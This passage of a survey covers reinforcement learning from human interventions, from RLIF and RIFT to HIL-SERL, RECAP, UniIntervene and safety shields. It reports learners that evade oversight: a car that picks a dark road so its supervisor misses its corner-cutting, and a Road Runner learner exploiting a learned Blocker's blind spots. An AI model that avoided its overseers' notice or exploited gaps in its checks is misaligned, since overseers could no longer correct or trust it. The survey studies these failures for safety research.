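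Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, using trained policies in place of human experts. The table gives the scores with the weakest expert on each task, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
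| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF did far better than its experts, while the imitation methods stayed closer to the level of theirs. Random interventions removed most of the benefit in the pen and walking tasks, which supports the idea that the timing of interventions is informative. In the hopping task, though, RLIF still scored 75 with random interventions, so timing can't explain the whole gain there. RLIF's advantage also shrank with good experts. With the best walking expert, it scored 109, while a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored 113.

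The simulated experts based their interventions on a trained value function, an advantage that a real supervisor may lack. Xue and colleagues point out that such interventions give the learner information about the environment's reward, which it is not supposed to have. Luo and colleagues found that RLIF's performance fell as the value function became less accurate.

RLIF was also tested with a human operator and a real robot arm. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success after seven rounds.

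Their theoretical guarantee offers less support for large improvements over a poor expert. Let V\* be the expected return of the best policy, and let V_ref and V_exp be the returns of the policy behind the expert's judgement and of the expert's own policy. If ε measures how often the learner disagrees with these two policies, the learner's return V satisfies

V\* − V ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

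The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V\* − V_exp, so Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good. But they also assume that the expert's policy is one of those that minimise interventions. The RLIF bound must then hold for a learner that copies the expert, which is possible only if the expert's return is within δε/(1 − γ) of V_ref. The experiments are therefore the main evidence that RLIF can far outperform a poor expert. The assumption also means that a learner cannot distinguish a poor expert's policy from a better one from interventions alone.

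### The face of policies that avoid interventions

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) explain this problem in general terms. They study the simplest kind of supervision, an emergency stop, where the supervisor gives no corrective action.

For a given policy, let d(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the learner spends in state s taking action a:

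d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

These shares add up to 1. If φ(s,a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes after action a in state s, the policy's expected intervention rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a)

This is a weighted sum, so it is linear in d. An equal mixture of two distributions has an intervention rate halfway between theirs.

If the learner can use any policy, including random ones, the possible distributions form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape that usually has many more than three dimensions. The intervention rate is a linear function on this shape, so its lowest value may occur at a single corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Pronovost and colleagues call the part with the lowest intervention rate the *minimal-intervention face*. The policies on it are equally good at avoiding interventions but may perform very differently at the task.

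If the supervisor intervenes whenever the learner departs from the best policy, only that policy avoids intervention, so learning to avoid interventions solves the task. But if the supervisor forbids only one action in one state, a huge range of policies avoid intervention, including many that accomplish nothing.

For example, a spacecraft might choose once between landing gently, hovering and crashing, with returns of 100, 0 and −100. The possible distributions over these choices form a triangle with one corner for each choice. If the supervisor stops only crashes, the minimal-intervention face is the edge between landing and hovering. A policy that always hovers and one that always lands are both on this edge.

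Pronovost and colleagues measure the *informativeness* of the interventions by the largest difference in true reward between two distributions on the face:

sup over d, d′ in the face of Σ (d(s,a) − d′(s,a)) r\*(s,a)

Here r\* is the true reward function, which the learner doesn't know. Interventions are more informative when the difference is smaller. In the spacecraft example, the difference is 100. If the supervisor also stopped the craft from hovering, only landing would remain and the difference would be 0.

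The measure describes how narrow the face is, not whether the supervisor is right. A supervisor who stopped everything except hovering would also reduce the difference to 0, even though the spacecraft would never land.

The same failure appeared in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task. The supervisor intervened when the lander descended too quickly near the ground, so the RLIF learner avoided interventions by staying away from the ground. In Half Cheetah, a running task where the supervisor judged each action by its value, the RLIF learner bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

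### Using a prior policy to choose

Interventions can rule policies out, but the learner needs something else to choose among those that remain. *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning*, or RIFT, uses a *prior policy* π₀, which typically comes from behavioural cloning. It maximises

E Σ_t γᵗ [ −φ(s_t,a_t) − ω KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)) ]

The *KL divergence* measures how much the learner's action probabilities differ from the prior's, and ω sets the weight of that difference. When ω is close to 0, the learner first minimises interventions and then stays as close to the prior as it can.

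The version of RLIF that Pronovost and colleagues analyse favours the most random policy among those that avoid interventions, because its underlying algorithm rewards randomness. They show that this amounts to giving those policies no task reward. RIFT instead behaves as if the reward for each action were log π₀(a|s). In the spacecraft example, suppose the prior lands 60 per cent of the time, hovers 10 per cent and crashes 30 per cent.

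| Policy | Land | Hover | Crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| RLIF, as ω approaches 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| RIFT, as ω approaches 0 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 86 |

RIFT removes the crashes and keeps the prior's six-to-one preference for landing over hovering.

In a task with many steps, the learner also has to rule out actions that don't cause an intervention immediately but make a later one unavoidable. A steep dive at high altitude can be such an action if the lander can't slow down in time. If some policy can avoid interventions completely, no policy on the face takes such an action.

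Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's ideal solution never has a higher intervention rate than the prior, and has a lower one unless the prior was already on the face. RLIF's preference for randomness has no such guarantee, and can increase interventions if ω is too large. RIFT's guarantee covers interventions, not success at the task. If the face contains at least two distributions, no rule for choosing among them can suit every task, because another distribution will be better than the selected one under some reward function.

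To train the learner, RIFT gives each step a reward of −1 if the supervisor stopped the episode there and 0 otherwise. It then uses *residual Q-learning*, which learns how to adjust the prior without requiring the reward that the prior was designed to earn.

If the program treats an interruption as the true end of an episode, the learner loses all later reward, as in Möhn's pole-balancing experiment. Pronovost and colleagues set the intervention penalty to zero and found that this effect alone made the learner avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore still counts the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

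### Delay, noise and a prior that does not help

Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods in Lunar Lander with supervisors who reacted late, missed problems or intervened for no reason. They evaluated the trained policies without a supervisor.

| Supervision during training | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or noise | 62–66% | 99% |
| Intervention 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
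| Intervention 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 80% of due interventions missed at each step | 31% | 99% |
| 99% of due interventions missed at each step | 20% | 95% |
| False intervention in 80% of normal-length episodes | 47% | 92% |
| False intervention in 99% of normal-length episodes | 59% | 61% |

When an intervention is delayed, it depends on earlier events as well as the current state and action, so the penalty falls on the wrong step. Missed interventions are less serious because, on average, they only make the penalty smaller. False interventions cut episodes short, so the learner sees less of what happens later. RLIF's results varied widely between runs, with margins of about 20 percentage points in many rows, so the differences between its results in the table may mean little.

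RIFT outperformed RLIF by the most when the interventions were uninformative and the prior was good. Results stayed near their best when ω changed by a factor of ten or more. In some tests, the supervisor objected to speeds at which the expert normally landed. RIFT then learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

RIFT still failed where neither the prior nor the supervisor supplied the missing information. With a supervisor who watched only the lander's horizontal movement, RIFT's failures were all crashes into the ground. Pronovost and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch only to avoid interventions, expecting it to be useless as a prior. This policy succeeded almost half the time, but RIFT did not meaningfully change its performance, because the policy had already learned everything it could from the interventions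 and had no other information about the task.

All these experiments used a trained policy or a fixed rule as the supervisor. Pronovost and colleagues did not test human subjects, because they wanted precise control over when interventions happened.

### When people step in

People supervising robots in the Q-OIL study tended to intervene when progress stalled. Teegavarapu and colleagues modeled this by comparing the value of the current state with the value k steps earlier and treating an intervention as likely if the improvement was below a threshold. They then tested how well different models predicted interventions in held-out data.

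| Model of the supervisor | Predicted interventions that happened | Actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |

The progress model did best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen. People's decisions therefore depend on much that the model leaves out.

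In RLIF, the last action before an intervention may not be the one that caused it. If a robot has been stuck for ten steps, the learner has to infer from many examples which earlier action got it stuck. The human's actions are not a reliable guide either. They were better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the person, and 30 per cent of the stretches under human control left the robot further from its goal.

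The choice of simulated supervisor also affected which learning method looked best. When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, the methods ranked in the same order as they did with the progress model. The model based on poor actions, which resembles the one used to test RLIF, favoured HG-DAgger. With real people, RLIF failed to learn either task within 8,000 and 12,000 steps. The test was small and training was short, but the result makes RLIF's performance with simulated experts a less convincing guide to how it would work with people.

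### A gate trained on human judgement

Xue and colleagues' method, Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA), lets a program decide when the human should take over and asks the human to judge its decisions. It assumes that people are better at comparing outcomes than at constantly watching the robot or controlling it.

When the gate requests help, the human takes control for a fixed number of steps, usually four. The human says whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of control went better than the previous one. AGSA fits a reward function r_ψ to these comparisons, so that stretches with a higher total are more likely to be preferred. The gate's reward for a request is

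I(s) + λ Σ r_ψ(s,a)

where I(s) is the human's verdict on the request, the sum covers the steps under human control, and λ sets the weight of the preferences. The gate learns the long-term value of requesting help and of leaving the learner in control, and chooses the higher one.

The learner gets a reward of −1 for its last action before each handover and 0 for its other actions, much as in RLIF. It does not train on the human's actions, so it can't copy the human's mistakes. It still benefits when the human moves it to a better state.

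Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in a driving simulator with students who had little or no experience using it. They added random control delays and speed changes to make good supervision harder. Each method trained a learner for 20,000 steps, and the learner then drove alone.

| Method | Steps needing human involvement | Safety violations in training | Success when tested | Safety violations per test episode |
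|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |

AGSA doubled RLIF's success rate with less than half the human involvement, but the car it trained had more safety violations per episode. The students rated their anxiety at 2.0 out of 5 with AGSA and 4.3 with RLIF. The averages cover only three runs of each method.

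Preferences mattered more to the gate than verdicts on individual requests. In a simulated walking task, AGSA's average score fell from 118 to 36 without the preferences, and to 100 without the verdicts. Using r_ψ directly as the learner's reward was much less reliable, probably because AGSA had fitted it to human behaviour and the learner often behaved differently. In these simulations, a program generated the preferences by comparing true rewards, so the preferences contained information about the task that real people might not provide.

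A learned gate can also miss dangerous situations, and these misses receive no direct correction because the human gives a verdict only after the gate has requested help. The gate also keeps learning, so the same action by the learner may bring a penalty early in training and none later, and the induced environment is therefore not fixed.

### Ignoring a correction or avoiding it

A learner that ignores a correction doesn't benefit from it. Robohub gives the example of a person grabbing a robot's arm as it is about to spill a drink. Many robots treat the push as a disturbance, so when the person lets go, they return to their original path and spill the drink. A safely interruptible learner whose reward omits the cost of spilling would also keep this fault, because it is designed so that interruptions don't change the behavior it learns.

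Penalising interventions makes the learner respond to them, but it can reduce the penalties by avoiding the supervisor as well as by avoiding the mistake. This builds the adversarial incentive described earlier into the reward. Suppose a car cuts corners, and its driver notices 90 per cent of the time on a well-lit road but only 10 per cent of the time on a dark one. After some training, the car cuts corners on 20 per cent of its trips on the well-lit road, so it expects 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 penalties per trip there. If it takes the dark road and cuts corners on every trip, it expects only 0.1. A car that minimises interventions would therefore choose the dark road and keep cutting corners, unless it could cut corners on fewer than about 11 per cent of trips on the well-lit road.

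## Training robots with human takeovers

A learner that loses reward for every takeover has an incentive to avoid its supervisor's notice, like the car on the dark road. Robot trainers can remove that incentive by rewarding only task success and using takeovers as extra experience. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that works this way. Luo was also the first author of RLIF, which penalised takeovers.

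### One training loop

One of HIL-SERL's tasks is to push a memory module into its slot on a computer motherboard. Too much force tilts the module in the gripper, and too little leaves it sticking out. Training goes as follows:

1. **Success classifier.** An operator steers the arm by remote control for about five minutes, collecting roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else. A network learns to tell them apart, with 97 per cent accuracy on this task. The robot earns a reward only when the classifier reports success.
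2. **Demonstrations.** The operator performs the task 20 times, and these steps go into a demonstration buffer.
3. **Autonomous attempts.** The policy picks a movement ten times a second, for at most ten seconds per attempt.
4. **Takeovers.** The operator watches and can take control at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a joystick-like device that moves in three dimensions.
5. **Storage.** The operator's steps go into both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for new experience. The robot's own steps go only into the second.
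6. **Update.** An off-policy algorithm draws half of each training batch from each buffer and adjusts the value estimates and the policy.

Storing corrections twice gives them extra weight. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps of demonstrations and 3,000 steps of corrections, and the other buffer holds 32,000 steps, the total for this task. The algorithm then draws each correction about seven times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

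The update estimates the virtual policy value from executed actions, so in principle the robot learns how well it would do alone. The stored steps also remain accurate as the operator intervenes less, because they describe how the arm and the motherboard respond to movements.

Luo and colleagues warn that if long takeovers keep ending in success, the value network overestimates values and training may become unstable, especially early on. They recommend making specific corrections and letting the robot explore between them. They used long takeovers themselves at first, when the policy was too weak to benefit from small corrections, and shortened them as it improved. The share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero.

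### Better and faster than imitation

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which imitates the operator's corrections. Both methods had the same number of demonstrations and attempts, and a similar number of takeovers.

| Task | Training hours | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger time per task | HIL-SERL time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
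| USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Cable clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Handover between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL trained 12 policies in just under 24 hours altogether, and each succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Even with no failures in 100 trials, a policy's true failure rate could be up to about 3 per cent. HG-DAgger averaged a 54 per cent success rate on the ten tasks where the researchers used it.

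The robot trained with reinforcement learning became faster than the one trained by imitation because discounting makes an earlier success worth more. With the discount factor of 0.97 used for the memory module, a success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 at the start of the attempt, and one after 8.3 seconds is worth about 0.08. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the operator and gives no extra reward for finishing sooner.

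### What the takeovers contributed

To test the value of takeovers, Luo and colleagues removed them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30.

| Training | Memory module | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or takeovers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

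Takeovers were necessary for the two assembly tasks, where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it senses. They were unnecessary for flipping, a quick movement that an operator can hardly correct halfway through. HIL-SERL also learned to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts, without any corrections.

The comparison shows that takeovers helped, but not how. A takeover brings the robot to states it might not have reached alone, which is a form of exploration, and adds examples of good actions to the demonstration buffer. Storing the operator's steps only in the other buffer would help separate these two effects, but Luo and colleagues did not report that test.

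The operators' contribution to safety is even harder to judge. They could step in before the robot reached a state it couldn't recover from, but a low-level controller also limited how hard the arm could push, which let the robot try random movements against delicate parts. No experiment measured how much damage the operators prevented.

### Marking corrections as good actions

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for each task. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) instead use a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their company, Physical Intelligence, first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A method called RECAP then improves it on a particular task, using the model's own attempts and an expert's corrections.

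After each round of attempts, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with failure counted as a very large number of steps. RECAP uses these predictions to calculate an action's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than expected. Suppose the network predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 130. The prediction fell by 70 in 50 steps, so the advantage is 20.

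RECAP labels each recorded action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and as negative otherwise. The model then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works on its own, it always receives the positive label, so it favours actions like those labelled positive in training.

RECAP labels every correction positive, whatever its calculated advantage. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts' corrections vary in quality. RECAP's expert operators may correct better than the people in the Q-OIL study did, but the method cannot label their bad corrections as negative.

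The robot's own actions before a correction still get calculated labels, but these can understate a mistake that the operator later fixed, because the second network learns from what actually followed, including the operator's actions. If the robot bends a cardboard flap at step 100 and the operator repairs it in time to finish the box at step 300, the network learns that a bent flap leaves 200 steps to go, even though a robot working alone might never have finished. HIL-SERL's update avoids this in principle by using the robot's own next action.

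Amin and colleagues measured both the success rate and the *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. Three of their experiments ran for two rounds each:

| Task | Data collected in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts without corrections | Over 90% success, throughput up by 50% |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts without corrections | 97% success |
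| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts without corrections, 360 with | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, throughput doubled |

Throughput on the box task fell after the first round, then rose. On two other tasks, making espresso and folding a wide range of clothes, the full method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures compared with a model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

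The two T-shirt experiments show that a model with a good start can improve a lot without corrections. The box experiment combined corrections with many unassisted attempts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections. Amin and colleagues think that corrections mostly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions, while its own attempts improve speed and finer details.

Sirius, an earlier method for robots that learn while deployed, also treats corrections specially. According to *UniIntervene++*, Sirius uses takeovers as examples to copy and as evidence of how much people trust the robot, and weights its training data accordingly. It mainly imitates the corrections, whereas RECAP also learns from the outcomes of its attempts.

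### Letting a program take over

The Q-OIL study found that operators often step in because the robot is stuck. *UniIntervene*, published in June 2026, gives most of this work to a program that monitors for stalled progress.

The program relies on an estimate V of how far the task has advanced, from 0 to 1. A network learns this in advance from recorded attempts, where each step of a successful attempt has a label that rises steadily from 0 to 1 and each step of a failed one has the label 0. If ΔV is the change in V over one step, the risk at step t is

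R_t = (1 − V_t) Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔV_{t−i}), summed over i = 0 to 7

The term in brackets is how far progress fell short of 0.005, a pace that would complete the task in 200 steps. Recent steps count for more. A network predicts R_t, and the program takes over when the prediction is above zero. If V has been stuck at 0.4 for eight steps, R_t is about 0.017 and the program takes over. If V has been rising by 0.01 a step, R_t is about −0.017 and the robot continues.

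The factor 1 − V_t is meant to make interventions less likely near the end of the task. But it scales the result without changing its sign, so by the formula alone it would not affect the decision. The trained trigger may behave differently, because it also learns from labelled examples of stalls, declines and sudden drops.

After taking over, the program searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier situations for the one most like the present. Each situation is paired with a more advanced state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. A recovery policy trained by imitation makes eight movements towards the state paired with the closest match. The robot's own policy then resumes unless the trigger fires again, and a human can step in if the recovery fails.

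UniIntervene succeeded 88 per cent of the time and HIL-SERL 81 per cent, across five tasks with 20 test attempts per task. A gap of seven successes in 100 attempts could easily be chance. The drop in human control is larger, from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent of training steps, but the 14.6 per cent does not include the work of collecting the earlier attempts for the memory.

Performance depended on choosing where to go as well as detecting the stall. On two tasks, removing the remembered goals did not change the trigger's accuracy, but success fell from 95 to 85 per cent and the share of steps under human control rose from 11.1 to 16.1 per cent.

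### When the second controller learns too

UniIntervene's program stays the same while the robot improves, so help that was useful at first can become unnecessary or even get in the way. Its successor, UniIntervene++, followed in October 2026 with a *scheduler* that learns during training. The scheduler repeatedly chooses among three controllers:

- the robot's current policy
- *trajectory correction*, which steers the arm back to a point on a successful demonstration
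- *CodePolicy*, a program that combines basic arm and gripper movements into a plan for the task, using estimates of where the objects are

Each controller runs for a limited time, after which the scheduler chooses again. The scheduler returns control to the robot by choosing the robot's policy. It uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each choice, and its reward is the task reward minus penalties for time and for each use of either helper. The robot itself learns exactly as in HIL-SERL, and the helpers' steps go into both buffers. Humans are outside this scheme and can override any of the three controllers.

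The robot's stored steps remain valid when the scheduler changes how it assigns control, but the scheduler's records go out of date as the robot improves, because old results from the robot's policy underestimate what it can do now. If CodePolicy was reliable early on, the scheduler could keep choosing it and never collect the results showing that the robot had caught up.

UniIntervene++ therefore sets aside periods in which the scheduler must leave the robot in control. The robot passes if it advances far enough along the path of a demonstration without straying too far from it. These periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the robot strays or becomes unsafe.

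On a task where the robot moves a ring, its success rate when tested at intervals rose from 0 to 88 per cent during training, while its share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent. To find out what mattered, the researchers changed one part of the system at a time:

| Training | Moving a ring | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| No scheduler, helpers or human corrections | 0% | 0% |
| Without CodePolicy | 0% | 0% |
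| Without trajectory correction | 50% | 47% |
| All three controllers, chosen with fixed probabilities | 75% | 80% |
| Full UniIntervene++ | 88% | 85% |

Having good helpers mattered more than learning when to use them. Without CodePolicy, the robot rarely reached a success it could learn from, which suggests that the helpers mainly aided exploration. Letting the scheduler learn added 13 percentage points on one task and 5 on the other. All the versions with a scheduler kept the unassisted periods, so the separate effect of those periods is unknown.

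Across five tasks, UniIntervene++ succeeded in 89.7 per cent of tests, compared with 83.7 per cent for both HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. Humans controlled only 0.77 per cent of its training steps, against 54 per cent for HIL-SERL. But the robot didn't need less help overall, because humans and automatic helpers together controlled 56 per cent of the steps.

Replacing a person with a program also changes which mistakes the second controller can catch. The scheduler uses a frozen copy of the robot's own visual network, so it may miss problems that the network misses but a human operator might notice. UniIntervene has a similar weakness, because a poor estimate of progress can make its program intervene too early or too late.

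### Human effort and unassisted tests

The share of steps under human control is an unreliable measure of effort. One university laboratory ran HIL-SERL as a comparison for both UniIntervene and UniIntervene++, using the same model of robot arm and the same type of control device. Three tasks had the same names in both sets of experiments, but the operators' share of control on them differed widely between the two sets.

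| Task | Human control in the UniIntervene experiments | Human control in the UniIntervene++ experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a tube | 30% | 40% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 31% | 63% |
| Folding a towel | 50% | 77% |

HIL-SERL's average success rate was also below 85 per cent in both sets of experiments, whereas Luo and colleagues reported perfect scores. Differences in tasks, equipment, amount of training or operators could all have contributed to the gap. None of these experiments compares skilled operators with novices. RECAP used experts, while the HIL-SERL and UniIntervene papers do not describe their operators' experience.

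The share of time a human is in control also leaves out the time spent watching. UniIntervene++ took 29 minutes to learn to insert a USB plug, with a human in control for about 17 seconds. HIL-SERL would have needed about 15 minutes of human control over the same period. With either method, someone had to be ready to override the robot for the whole 29 minutes. Amin and colleagues count attempts rather than hours, but if each of the 720 box attempts with corrections took the full ten minutes allowed, experts would have watched for 120 hours.

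A robot can also look competent during training because its operator keeps taking over. Luo and colleagues note that HG-DAgger's success rate during training probably overstates what the policy could do alone, because frequent takeovers led to many of the successes. For this reason, *ReF-HIL* measures the effect of its components by running separate tests of the final policies without human intervention.

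HIL-SERL's test trials also appear to have been unassisted, since takeovers had fallen to zero by the end of training. In other demonstrations, people deliberately moved the motherboard or forced the gripper open, and the robot adjusted or picked the object up again. RECAP's model made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption.

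Testing a robot without a human is not enough to show what it has learned if an automatic helper may still be running. UniIntervene++ tested the robot's own policy separately on the ring task, and it achieved the full 88 per cent. UniIntervene is designed to keep its recovery program running after training, so its 88 per cent average may be the joint score of the robot and the program.

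## Learning with a shield that may later be removed

A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, can raise a robot's test score, as a recovery program can. A learner that trains with a shield may never learn why the blocked actions are dangerous, which can cause accidents if the shield is later removed.

### How a shield works

Designers begin with a safety rule, such as "never leave the road", and a model of how the environment behaves. The model can leave out everything that has no bearing on the rule. A program then computes the *risk* of each action in each state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

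risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) F(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

Here F(s′) is the probability of breaking the rule from s′ under the safest possible policy. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of breaking the rule if the learner takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ.

Suppose a car is approaching a bend. If it slides to the edge of the road, it will leave the road 30 per cent of the time even with the best driving. Keeping its speed causes a slide 10 per cent of the time, so the risk of leaving the road is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Slowing down causes a slide 2 per cent of the time, for a risk of 0.006, and hard braking never causes one. With δ at 0.01, the shield blocks the car from keeping its speed.

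The shield can enforce this by *masking*, which removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses. Let S(s,a) be 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the shielded policy as

π_S(a|s) = π(a|s) S(s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) S(s,b)

The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. If the shield forbids every action, a default policy takes over. Pranger and Könighofer's shield instead allows only the least risky actions in that case.

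The alternative is *replacement*, where the learner proposes whatever it likes and the shield swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, such as braking. The same policy can then behave quite differently:

| Action | Risk | Learner's own policy | With masking | With braking as the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.03 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow down | 0.006 | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| Brake hard | 0 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

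Masking keeps the learner's three-to-one preference for slowing down over braking, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions. Replacement works with any algorithm, but differences between the proposed and executed actions can bias learning.

The threshold limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk over a trajectory. A car with a 1 per cent chance of leaving the road at each of 100 bends has a 63 per cent chance of leaving it at least once.

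### What a shield can guarantee

A shield with a threshold of zero can rule out accidents, but only if its model is right in certain respects. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) identify what the model must get right when the learner sees only part of its situation. Their shield keeps a list of every state the learner might be in. It allows an action only if the learner will still have a way to satisfy the rule, whatever it observes next.

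This shield needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rule only covers what to avoid, the model may include transitions that never happen. The shield may then block more than it needs to, but the safety guarantee still holds. A real transition that is missing from the model can cause an accident. If the rule also requires the learner to reach a goal, the model must include exactly the transitions that are possible, because the shield could otherwise rely on a way out that doesn't exist. Even then, the learner reaches the goal only if it keeps trying all the allowed actions, and there is no limit on how long this takes.

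Looking further ahead also takes more computing time. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute risks while the learner is on its way to its next decision. In their tests, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. But a shield that looks too few steps ahead can let the learner reach a state where every action is dangerous.

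Uncertainty in the model makes a shield more restrictive. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a train on a track whose slope is unknown at first. As the shield learns the slope, it can use a shorter braking distance and let the train drive more aggressively. Without this learning, the final policies were worse in all the paper's examples.

### A human who trains a replacement

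If nobody can write down a model, a person can block unsafe actions instead. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on Atari games in *Trial without Error*, using a classifier that gradually learned to take over the blocking from the person. Abel and colleagues had suggested such a classifier for environments too large for a list of forbidden actions.

The experiment had three stages:

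1. **Human oversight.** For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe one to the game instead, and the learner received a penalty in place of its reward.
2. **Training the Blocker.** A neural network, the *Blocker*, learned to predict which actions the human had blocked. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe if possible, even if it also blocked some safe actions.
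3. **Automatic oversight.** The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose an outcome in each game to treat as one.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
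| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The learners in Pong and Space Invaders played well despite the blocking.

The experiments used catastrophes that the learner could avoid at the last moment, so the human needed no skill at the game. Blocking is harder when the mistake comes earlier, as with the lander's steep dive at high altitude, because a person who waits until the disaster is close will act too late.

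### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could gain by causing a catastrophe. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate never seemed to fall to zero.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often the Pong learner proposed a catastrophic action after it had mastered the game with the Blocker in place.

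| Policy | Still learning | Catastrophic proposals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random according to its probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always takes its preferred action | Yes | 0.079 |
| Chooses at random according to its probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always takes its preferred action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the learner's choices didn't help while it was still learning, so randomness was not the main cause. The likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. A learner that has stopped making a mistake no longer sees examples of it, so its estimate of how bad the mistake is drifts until it tries the mistake again. In the trained Pong policy, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore never stopped overseeing the learner.

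### Road Runner and the cost of human labour

In Road Runner, learners often find that they score more by dying at a particular moment and repeating part of the first level than by going on to the second. The Blocker's first version prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

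The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop. If any learned filter mistakenly allows actions that earn more reward, the learner can come to exploit those mistakes.

In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe even with other learners, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The boundary there was simple and easy to see, which probably made catastrophes much easier to block.

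Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N

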